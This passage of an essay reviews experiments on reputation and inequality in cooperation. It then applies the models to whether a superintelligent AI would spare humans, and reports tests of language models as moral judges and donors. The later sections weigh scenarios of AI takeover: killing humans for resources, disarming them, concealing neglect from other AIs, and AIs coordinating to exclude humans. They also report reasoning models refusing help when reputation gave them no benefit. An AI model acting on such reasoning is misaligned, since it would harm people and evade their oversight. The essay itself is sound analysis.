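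Reputation could also make a group unequal when nobody starts with an advantage, because people who cooperate early might attract more and more partners. Tsvetkova (2021) examined this in *The effects of reputation on inequality in network cooperation games*, using a simulation and data from nine earlier experiments. In these experiments, groups of ten or more people played games such as the prisoner's dilemma, with or without information about others' past conduct. Tsvetkova measured how unequal the final payoffs were and how closely they followed players' rates of cooperation.

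When players met at random, information about past conduct made payoffs more equal in seven of eight comparisons. Reputation leads more people to cooperate, and people who behave alike tend to earn similar amounts. When players could choose their partners, payoffs became more unequal in ten of 23 comparisons, about what chance would produce, and only one experiment showed a clear increase in inequality. In that experiment, players without reputational information didn't know what each of their own partners had done, so they had little basis for excluding defectors.

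Payoffs also tended to follow cooperation more closely when players had information about past behavior, though the evidence for this was weaker. Under partner choice, the result was statistically significant only after Tsvetkova excluded eight comparisons in which nearly everyone cooperated. The overall tests count how many comparisons went in each direction, without accounting for the size of the effects.

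Together with Hackel and Zaki's results, this suggests that the problem comes from unequal means, not from reputation itself. Tsvetkova makes the related point that matching payoffs to cooperation is a weaker standard of fairness if some people can cooperate more only because they started with more. The results for random matching also fit the models of indirect reciprocity, most of which assume that people can't choose whom they meet.

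### What changes when people choose their partners

Melamed, Simpson and colleagues (2022), in *Inequality and cooperation in social networks*, separated the effect of a partner's wealth from the effect of how that wealth can benefit others. They placed 1,080 people in 40 online networks, where each person began with about four partners. In each of 19 rounds, players gave the same amount, from 0 to 50 units, to each partner. Every third round, they could drop one partner and form a link with someone else if that person agreed. Some networks started with equal endowments, and others started with a Gini coefficient of 0.3, roughly that of Austria.

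In half of the networks, every gift doubled in value, whoever gave it. In the other half, gifts from wealthier players were worth more to the recipient. Players gave less to wealthier partners when every gift doubled, and more when wealthier players' gifts were worth more. They preferred wealthy people as new partners in both conditions, but about twice as strongly in the second.

About 15% of the players lost all their partners. The risk was highest where endowments were unequal and wealth made gifts more valuable, even though players cooperated more under those conditions. Melamed and colleagues conclude that poor people are more likely to be pushed out of networks despite their willingness to cooperate, but the comparison they stress is between conditions, not between rich and poor players. The evidence that inequality itself grew is weaker. Final inequality was slightly higher when wealth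 made gifts more valuable, but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

In *Partner choice and cooperation in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality*, Stallen, Snijder and colleagues (2023) found a stronger effect in pairs who played the public goods game of Hauser and colleagues. They divided 336 people into groups of eight, with four types of player: each received 75 or 25 units per round and had a productivity of 1.7 or 1.3. In half of the groups, the experimenters assigned partners. In the rest, players ranked the four types in each of the 24 rounds, and a computer matched them by their rankings.

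A partner with both advantages who contributes everything adds about 64 units to the other player's payoff, compared with 16 from a partner with neither. The stronger partner can therefore keep three quarters of the endowment and still add as much as a weak partner who contributes everything. Players put a partner with both advantages first in 65% of their rankings. Players with neither advantage were paired with each other in 67% of rounds, although they ranked their own type first in only 17%. The weakest players thus formed pairs mostly because others rejected them, whereas the agents in Johnson and Smirnov's model seek out equals.

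Players contributed about 71% of their endowment when their partner had both advantages, but 51% when their partner had neither. The table shows how this affected the two types of player.

| | Players with both advantages | Players with neither |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all endowments | 38% | 12% |
| Share of earnings, assigned partners | 34% | 20% |
| Share of earnings, chosen partners | 52% | 9% |

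Cooperation shifted income towards the weakest players when partners were assigned, but away from them when players could choose their partners. There was no clear evidence that partner choice raised the group's total income. Players knew only each other's type and couldn't see how a particular person had behaved before, so a poor player had no chance to attract partners by building a reputation. Stallen and colleagues leave open how far information about past cooperation could make up for a lack of resources.

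Both experiments are consistent with the calculation for inclusive norms, because players who gave generously to a partner could hope for more from that same partner, and under direct reciprocity the partner's capacity to give back should matter. But the results limit where an inclusive norm could protect weak people. Although such a norm can damage the reputation of donors who refuse to help, it can't make weak people attractive as partners if donors are free to choose others.

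### Giving among neighbours

In the four Colombian communities studied by Redhead and colleagues, by contrast, the players knew each other and had real differences in wealth. Many lived in long-term poverty, and some had fled violence elsewhere in the country. In the giving game, each player received coins worth about five to eight dollars and could keep them or give them to neighbours by placing them on their photographs. The choices were secret, so players couldn't improve their reputations by giving.

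Players mostly gave to people they personally considered generous. People with a general reputation for generosity also received more, with correlations between 0.50 and 0.66 across the four communities. This supports the assumption of indirect reciprocity that a good reputation attracts help. But the correlations don't prove that reputation caused the gifts, since people may both praise and help those they like.

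Many poorer people who couldn't afford to give much still received coins. People whom many neighbours called selfish were slightly more likely than others to receive gifts. Redhead and colleagues suspect that these were often the poorest people, whom others helped because of their need. This is a conjecture, because their statistical model doesn't include wealth. If they are right, poverty damages reputations, as the models with phenotypic defectors predict, but people with bad reputations still get some help.

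The neighbours also disagreed about one another. In two of the communities, people whom many considered generous were also considered selfish by many. This is evidence against models that give everyone a single, public reputation and for models in which each person forms a private opinion of others. If opinions are private, a few people who understand a poor neighbour's situation may keep helping that neighbour even if most others think badly of them.

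Other experiments find that people respond to need. In *Good Samaritans in Networks*, Chiang (2015) found that rich people shared income with poor neighbours in a laboratory network, and that inequality fell most where the very rich and the very poor were directly linked. In *Children consider others’ need and reputation in costly sharing decisions* (2025), children shared more with needy recipients when need was all they knew about them. Most of the models leave out this motive. Since people may help the weak because they are in need, these experiments don't prove that helping them benefits the helper through reputation.

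### The norms people bring with them

Participants bring expectations from ordinary life that differ from the exchange described in models of reciprocity. Chen and Saxe (2026), in *Expectations of Reciprocal Generosity Are Specific to Equal Relationships*, ran six online experiments with 599 American adults, some using short stories and others using games for money. People expected a recipient to return a favour only if the two were equals. Otherwise, they expected the person who had been generous to be generous again.

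This fits Jones's generous norm, under which the strong give more than they get. It may also protect the weak from blame for failing to repay, but it could make the strong reluctant to start helping. If one gift leads others to expect five more, a donor who gives up 1 unit per gift may have to give up 6 to avoid disappointing them. The simple donation game includes only the loss from the first gift.

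In *Inequality and Visibility of Wealth in Experimental Social Networks*, Nishi, Shirado and colleagues (2015) found that making wealth visible reduced cooperation and left people with fewer connections and less wealth overall. High initial inequality did little harm on its own. Observers need to know who is poor to excuse them for giving little, but that information may make people less willing to help at all.

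Most of these experiments involved little money. The average endowment in the networks of Melamed and colleagues was worth one dollar, and players in the experiment by Stallen and colleagues earned a bonus of about one euro. Stallen and colleagues cite analyses in which stakes often made little difference, but these covered various games and found that stakes did affect generosity when one person alone decided how to divide money. People may therefore give away a few cents more freely than a month's wages, which would make the rich look more willing to help than they are. The Colombian games involved more money relative to local incomes.

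### Whether people get credit for helping the weak

The experiments with richer and poorer givers show how people judge those who have less to give. An inclusive norm also requires observers to judge a donor as harshly for refusing a poor person as for refusing a rich one. Hackel and Zaki varied the wealth of givers but not recipients, and Melamed and colleagues had players give the same amount to every partner, so neither experiment could test whether observers do this.

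*Reputation-based reciprocity in human–bot and human–human networks* (2025) comes closer to the question, though it compares human and bot recipients rather than richer and poorer ones. Participants decided whether to give tokens to another person or to a bot. Some choices were private, while others would be revealed to an observer who might later help the participant. Having a reputation at stake about quadrupled the odds of giving, equivalent to raising the chance of giving from 50% to 80%. People were much less willing to help bots than other people, but the gap was smaller when their reputation was at stake.

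Reputation can therefore increase help even to recipients whom donors would otherwise neglect, as an inclusive norm requires. But the gap didn't close, and people's reasons for neglecting a bot may not apply to a poor person. A more direct test would show observers the same donor refusing either a rich or a poor recipient, neither of whom could ever repay, and measure how much help the observers withhold from the donor in each case.

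## What the models imply for humans facing much stronger AI

Some writers hope that reputation could protect humans from superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses them at nearly everything. Humans could give such an AI almost nothing in return, but it might still treat them well to stay in good standing with other AIs.

*An appeal to AI superintelligence* (Miller, Häggström, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2023), an open letter on the forum LessWrong, makes this case directly to an AI that neither loves nor hates humans but could use their atoms for something else. The letter argues that if the AI killed humans and seized their property, other powerful AIs might see this as a breach of property rights and be less willing to trade with it. Sparing humans would show those AIs that they could trust it. In *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?*, Miller writes that humanity's best chance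 may be that even AIs that don't share human goals see a practical benefit in preserving humans. He cautiously puts the chance of survival at 10% to 40%.

The condition for helping in an inclusive population shows why the argument deserves attention. An AI does better to help humans if

w × q × (r/d) × s × b > c,

where b is now what it can get from other AIs and c is what it gives up for humans. The condition doesn't include what humans can do in return, so it can hold even if they can do nothing. But the argument needs five premises, and a growing gap in ability affects them differently.

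| Premise | Part of the model | Effect of growing inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Several strong AIs need each other's help | r/d, how often they need help | Against humans, if one AI pulls ahead of the others |
| Other AIs learn how humans are treated | q, the chance that they know | Unclear |
| Other AIs count neglect of humans as bad | The inclusive norm | Mostly against humans |
| Treating humans well costs little | c, including resources forgone | In favour for direct help, against for resources |
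| The strong don't drop the norm together | The share of AIs that ignore conduct towards humans | Against humans, if AIs coordinate more easily |

### Why usefulness may not be enough

A simpler argument is that AIs would spare humans because humans produce things. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, models an AI that gives no weight to human welfare but wants something that humans make, such as zinc. If it takes everything, it gets S once and only s in each later period, because humans move to a rival AI's territory or stop producing much. If it takes a moderate amount, it gets T in every period. Let δ be the weight it gives to the next period's payoff relative to this one's. Moderation is then better if

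δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T.

With S = 10, T = 6 and s = 2, the discount factor δ must be at least 0.5. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient and therefore to hold back, since backups would give it no natural lifespan.

In this model, humans are safe only because of what they can withhold, as in direct reciprocity. If the AI could get 7 per period by using the same land and energy itself, it would do better to replace them, however patient it was. Thompson points out that even an AI that is better than humans at everything might leave routine work to them and use its own time for tasks that only it can do. That is a good reason to keep humans, but only while their work is worth more than the resources they use. The reputation argument matters most when their work is worth less than those resources.

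### Whether strong AIs would need each other

Millidge, in his keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop (December 2025), asks when cooperation would evolve among many competing AIs. His conditions include roughly equal power and a memory of past conduct. He distinguishes an agent that is more powerful than any other from one that is more powerful than all the others combined. The first kind of agent could still be overpowered by a coalition, so it may benefit from a good reputation.

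But even an AI that has equals may rarely need their help. Millidge gives the example of a pharaoh who has to send a general to conquer new land, at the risk that the general will want to be pharaoh himself. An AI could send a copy of itself instead. If it needs another AI's help only once for every thousand times that humans need its help, r/d is 0.001. With b = 5 and the other factors at 1, the AI then loses an expected 0.005 by refusing a human, so helping is worthwhile only if the AI gives up less than that to do it.

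The best reply is that b, the value of being helped, may be much larger than 5. If another AI's help in an emergency is worth 5,000, the expected loss rises to 5 again. Good standing could also be valuable to an AI that never needs rescuing, because it may want to trade with other AIs or avoid being attacked by them.

AIs need each other less as the gap among them grows, because the strongest AI has less and less to gain from the rest. A growing gap between humans and AIs doesn't by itself have this effect.

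### Whether other AIs would know

AIs would probably be better than humans at keeping track of each other. Millidge expects them to have longer memories and to monitor one another by reading code and internal states rather than faces. The disappearance of eight billion people would also be hard to conceal. Miller and colleagues suggest that even aliens might notice, and might be able to tell whether the humans they met were survivors or later reconstructions.

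Slow neglect is easier to hide than a massacre. An AI that controls a region might also control what others learn about the humans there, whereas in its dealings with another strong AI, either one could report what the other did. As in the example of uneven visibility, neglecting humans can then benefit the AI even if everyone would condemn the neglect if they knew about it. Better monitoring therefore helps humans only if it covers what happens to them.

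Better monitoring could also make reputation unnecessary. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an essay on the website If Anyone Builds It, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describe FairBot, a program that can read another program's code and cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. They proved that two FairBots cooperate even if their code differs and is written in different programming languages. Superintelligences might be able to do something similar. If two of them can each check directly whether the other will keep a deal, neither needs to know how the other has treated humans.

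Humans couldn't take part, because they can't read an AI's mind well enough to predict what it will do as a superintelligence. The essay concludes that humans also shouldn't expect an AI to keep a promise to them.

### Whether neglect of humans would count

This premise seems the hardest to defend. Only observers who follow an inclusive norm lower an AI's reputation when it neglects humans, and an exclusive norm is just as stable. One reader of the letter by Miller and colleagues, writing as an AI that doesn't care about humans, asked why other AIs would trust it less in their dealings with it.

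The essay on If Anyone Builds It compares such an AI to a used-car salesman who is honest with mechanics and dishonest with customers who can't tell whether a car works. A mechanic who hears about the cheated customers learns something about the salesman's character, but has no reason to shop elsewhere. The essay also cites Europeans breaking treaties with Native American tribes once the tribes could no longer resist. European governments kept making treaties with each other.

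If the mechanic's inspections aren't perfect, he does have a reason to care. Suppose he can check only nine deals in ten and would lose 5 if the salesman cheated him on the other one. On average, he then loses 0.5 more per deal with this salesman than with one who is honest with everybody. Among AIs, this loss shrinks as they get better at checking one another. It grows for AIs that fall behind, because they can no longer understand the strongest ones and are in much the same position as humans.

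That suggests a more promising reason for an inclusive norm. AIs that expect newer AIs to overtake them might want a norm that protects the weak, for the same reason people buy insurance. If helping takes little effort, even a small risk of becoming weak is enough reason to support the norm.

One objection is that such a norm could protect AIs that have fallen behind without protecting humans. Humans would never be able to give AIs anything they need, so AIs could exclude them without losing any protection themselves. A defender could answer that a boundary between outdated AIs and humans is hard to trust, because an AI a million times as capable as the rest might see both as equally useless. An AI that worries about this would be safer under a norm with no minimum level of ability, but I know of no reason to assume that most AIs would reason this way rather than rely on a boundary that suits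 them.

Nothing like kinship would favour the inclusive norm between humans and AIs. In Jones's simulations, the generous norm needed kinship to displace the balanced one, and humans and AIs share no genes. The closest substitute may be that today's AIs learn from human writing. In the LessWrong discussion *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?*, one participant expects an AI built from a language model to be about as kind by default as humans, who create nature reserves for other species. But a society of AIs could learn human ideas about trust and reputation and apply them only to its own members. A commenter on Millidge's talk compares such a society to corporations, which have reputations and make agreements, and adds that a world containing only corporations would be dead.

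### Whether treating humans well costs little

Humans could gain from growing inequality mainly because a stronger AI would give up less to help them. In Jones's formula with t = 1/2, a donor of ability *a* gives up only 1/*a* to provide a benefit of 1. But an AI that spares humans also gives up the land, energy and materials they use, and a more capable AI could presumably do more with these. The table assumes, purely for illustration, that these resources are worth 0.0001 × *a* to the AI.

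| Ability of the AI | Cost of direct help | Resources forgone | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.0001 | 1.0001 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 1 | 1.0001 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 100 | 100 |

As inequality grows, an AI at first gives up less by treating humans well, and then gives up more. The increase does no harm if the help that AIs can give each other becomes more valuable at the same rate. For example, if that help is worth 5 at an ability of 100 and 50,000 at an ability of 1,000,000, the resources an AI gives up equal 0.2% of the help's value in both cases.

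In *Message to Any Future AI*, Turchin considers a young AI that is above human level but still improving and not yet all-powerful. He thinks preserving humans would benefit it only slightly, but that their atoms would be worth far less to it. *But why would the AI kill us?* replies that humans might build a competing superintelligence, and that killing them sounds much easier than monitoring them well enough to prevent it. If there is one chance in 10,000 per round that humans build a rival that would take 1,000 from the AI, the AI's expected loss from sparing them is 0.1 per round, ten times the 0.01 it might give up by helping them directly.

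An AI could reduce this risk without killing humans by taking away their computers. That would satisfy a norm that only requires it to keep humans alive, but their lives may not be good. Another reader of the letter by Miller and colleagues worried that such arguments might lower the risk of extinction but raise the risk of a future full of suffering.

Killing all humans also differs from an ordinary refusal because the AI never again has to give anything up to spare them. Suppose that sparing humans lowers an AI's payoff by 0.01 per round and that a refusal leads to an expected loss of 5. If the AI's next good act towards another AI restores its reputation, it loses 5 once and saves 0.01 in every later round. An AI that doesn't discount future payoffs gains more than it loses after 500 rounds. If other AIs never forgave it, it would lose far more than it saved, but they would have to keep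 refusing to help a partner who might be very useful to them.

Competition could also eliminate good treatment of humans, even if that treatment takes few resources. Another participant in the discussion of whether AIs might be slightly nice expects AIs to use most of their resources to compete with each other, and to modify themselves to stop wasting resources. But competition eliminates good treatment only if the treatment uses more resources than it brings in.

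### Whether the strong would agree to exclude humans

When the cost of helping is low, a few AIs that care about people could be enough to protect humans. With b = 5, a cost of 0.01 and the other factors at 1, just over 0.2% of AIs would need to refuse help to those that neglect humans.

The calculation assumes that AIs meet at random. If an AI that has neglected humans can choose its partners, it can deal only with the 99.8% that don't mind and lose almost nothing. To deter it, the AIs that do mind would need to control something the others can't get elsewhere, or there would have to be many more of them. Millidge hopes there will be many, and suggests making as many AIs as possible share human values, so that they have strong reasons to band together against one that doesn't. Humans would be protected mainly by those AIs' values, and reputation would extend that protection to dealings with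 AIs that don't share them.

The gain from excluding humans might also be too small to justify the effort of organising a change of norm. But AIs may find organising much easier than people do. Millidge expects them to exchange internal states directly and perhaps to merge into larger minds. If changing the norm took them no effort, even a tiny gain would be enough reason to do it.

Easy coordination among AIs could occasionally help humans. Millidge thinks a merged mind would need values that appeal to the minds joining it. If the group would lose 0.01 by sparing humans and one member would give up 0.05 to have them spared, the members can strike a bargain that leaves all of them better off. No such bargain is possible if no member cares about humans.

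### A single dominant AI

If one AI is stronger than all others together, or has merged with them, it needs nobody's help and can't be hurt by anyone's opinion of it. The left side of the condition is then zero, so helping fails the condition even at a cost of 0.01. Millidge says nothing checks such an AI, so the outcome for humans depends entirely on whether it shares human values. He also thinks a world with many AIs may drift towards this state, because there would be no way back from it.

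Miller and colleagues suggest more distant audiences. The AI might one day meet powerful aliens, or it might be living in a simulation that tests how it treats humans. Even an unlikely audience can make sparing humans worthwhile if doing so takes few enough resources. Suppose sparing humans would take a millionth of the AI's resources, and there is one chance in 10,000 that someone is watching who would punish it for killing them. Sparing them is then worthwhile if the punishment would take more than 1% of its resources.

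The aliens would have to satisfy the same premises as other AIs, including caring how the AI treats a species that can do nothing for them. The simulation argument avoids that difficulty, since humans who ran such a test would care. Its weakness is that nobody knows how to estimate the probability that the AI is in such a test. One commenter objected that similarly implausible assumptions could support the opposite conclusion. For example, an audience might reward an AI for using every resource efficiently.

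*Epistle to the Successor* (Chakrabarti, 2025), an updated version of the letter, puts more stress on an audience that the AI itself would create. Because no signal travels faster than light, an AI that spreads across space can't fully control its distant agents, which may develop goals of their own. If the AI spares the humans who made it, it helps establish a norm that creations don't destroy their creators, and its own creations might then spare it.

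This audience is more plausible than aliens, but it may never exist. Millidge points out that an AI might not send out a distant probe if it expected the probe to develop different goals. And if the AI can make sure its creations stay loyal, it doesn't need the norm.

Thompson's argument from human output still applies when nobody is observing the AI. An AI without rivals would tax humans rather than rob them if δ is high enough, by the same condition as before. Thompson also considers an AI that has only one opportunity to take anything. If humans produce just enough to live on, there is little to steal, so the AI may pay them in advance to produce more. It does so if its discounted gain from trade exceeds what it gets by ignoring them. If trade yields 5 and ignoring them yields 4, the AI must value a payoff in the next stage at no less than 80% of the same payoff now. But the AI has to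 want something that humans make, so this argument doesn't cover humans who have nothing to offer, whom reputation was supposed to protect.

### Language models as judges

Existing AI systems are much weaker than the ones in these arguments, but researchers can at least observe how they judge and give. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) tested 21 language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Each of 43,200 prompts described a donor who helped or refused to help someone with a good or bad reputation, and the model had to call the donor good or bad. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 2, all of which newer models have since overtaken.

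All but one of the models generally rated it good to help recipients with a good reputation and bad to refuse them, as in the leading eight. The exception, Llama 2 7B, gave nearly the same verdicts whatever the recipient's reputation. Most of the models also rated it good to help recipients with a bad reputation, but they differed on refusals, which put them somewhere between image scoring and simple standing.

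Pires and colleagues then simulated populations of 100 people who accept these verdicts and imitate successful behaviour. The table shows how often people helped under four standard norms when b was five times c and everyone shared the same opinions.

| Norm | Helping a bad recipient | Refusing a bad recipient | Share of encounters with help | Models near it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | bad | good | 96% | Llama 3.3 70B |
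| Simple standing | good | good | 75% | Newer versions in most families are moving towards it |
| Image scoring | good | bad | 51% | Claude 3.5 Haiku and several older or smaller models |
| Shunning | bad | bad | 24% | Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B, partly |

When people held private opinions instead, the ranking changed. Cooperation almost disappeared under Llama 3.3 70B's norm, while norms close to image scoring still supported a moderate amount.

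The recipients in the prompts differed in reputation but not in what they could do, so the study doesn't show whether the models would excuse someone for neglecting a person who can't give back. But since people who cannot help fare worse under simple standing than under image scoring, the shift towards simple standing may harm the weakest even if it increases cooperation overall.

The verdicts were also easy to change. When Pires and colleagues told the models that their goal was to maximise cooperation, every model tested moved towards image scoring. Nearly all models' judgements of donors also varied with the gender and cultural background that the names suggested, and varied even more with the situation. Training happened to produce these norms, and a different prompt can produce others.

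### Language models as donors

Vallinder and Hughes studied cooperation between language models in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (December 2024). *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Vallinder and Hughes gave the agents central access to information about each other's interactions and used games of fixed length. In such games, selfish players have no reason to cooperate in the last round, and therefore none in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

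Zhu and colleagues removed the central record and let recipients tell everyone else how a donor had treated them. They instructed each agent to maximise its own long-term payoff. No two agents met twice, so a recipient could never repay a donor directly. They proved that cooperation can be an equilibrium in a version of the donation game with no fixed end if agents value the next round's payoff at least c/b times as much as the current round's, though everyone refusing to help is also an equilibrium. The table shows how often the agents helped in this version. Reasoning models are language models that work through a problem at length before they answer.

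| Model | Type | Help without reports | Help with reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | chat | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o Mini | chat | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | chat | 8% | 60% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | chat | 0% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | reasoning | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2 | reasoning | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | reasoning | 0% | 69% |

Without reports, the reasoning models never helped. Even with reports, they mostly refused to help in games of fixed length, whereas some chat models still helped a lot. Reasoning models generally cooperated more when they had reason to give the future more weight. When Zhu and colleagues added an agent that always refused, the others helped it less and less as reports about it spread.

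The reasoning models responded to the prospect of a bad reputation much as the theory predicts, which is encouraging because the reputation argument depends on it. But they stopped helping when a good reputation couldn't benefit them. If stronger systems behave the same way, humans can't count on them to help out of kindness when one of the argument's five premises fails.

The design also made cooperation easier than it would be between humans and AIs. All agents had the same endowment, none was permanently unable to help, and each alternated between giving and receiving, which fixes r/d at one. The recipients who reported on donors were as capable as their audience, while humans would have to convince AIs that might not find them credible.

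Each agent made only four decisions as a donor, and Zhu and colleagues ran each condition five times. The researchers told the agents to be selfish, so the agents' choices show how well they can work out what benefits them, rather than what they would want without that instruction. The agents also couldn't change the rules. A far stronger AI might be able to choose its partners, control what others learn or stop depending on them.

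Even a system that treats the weak well today may not do so once it is much more capable. Pires and colleagues found very different norms in versions of the same model family, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The essay on If Anyone Builds It goes further and suggests thinking of a weak AI and its superintelligent successor as different people, noting that few adults feel bound by promises they made at age four.
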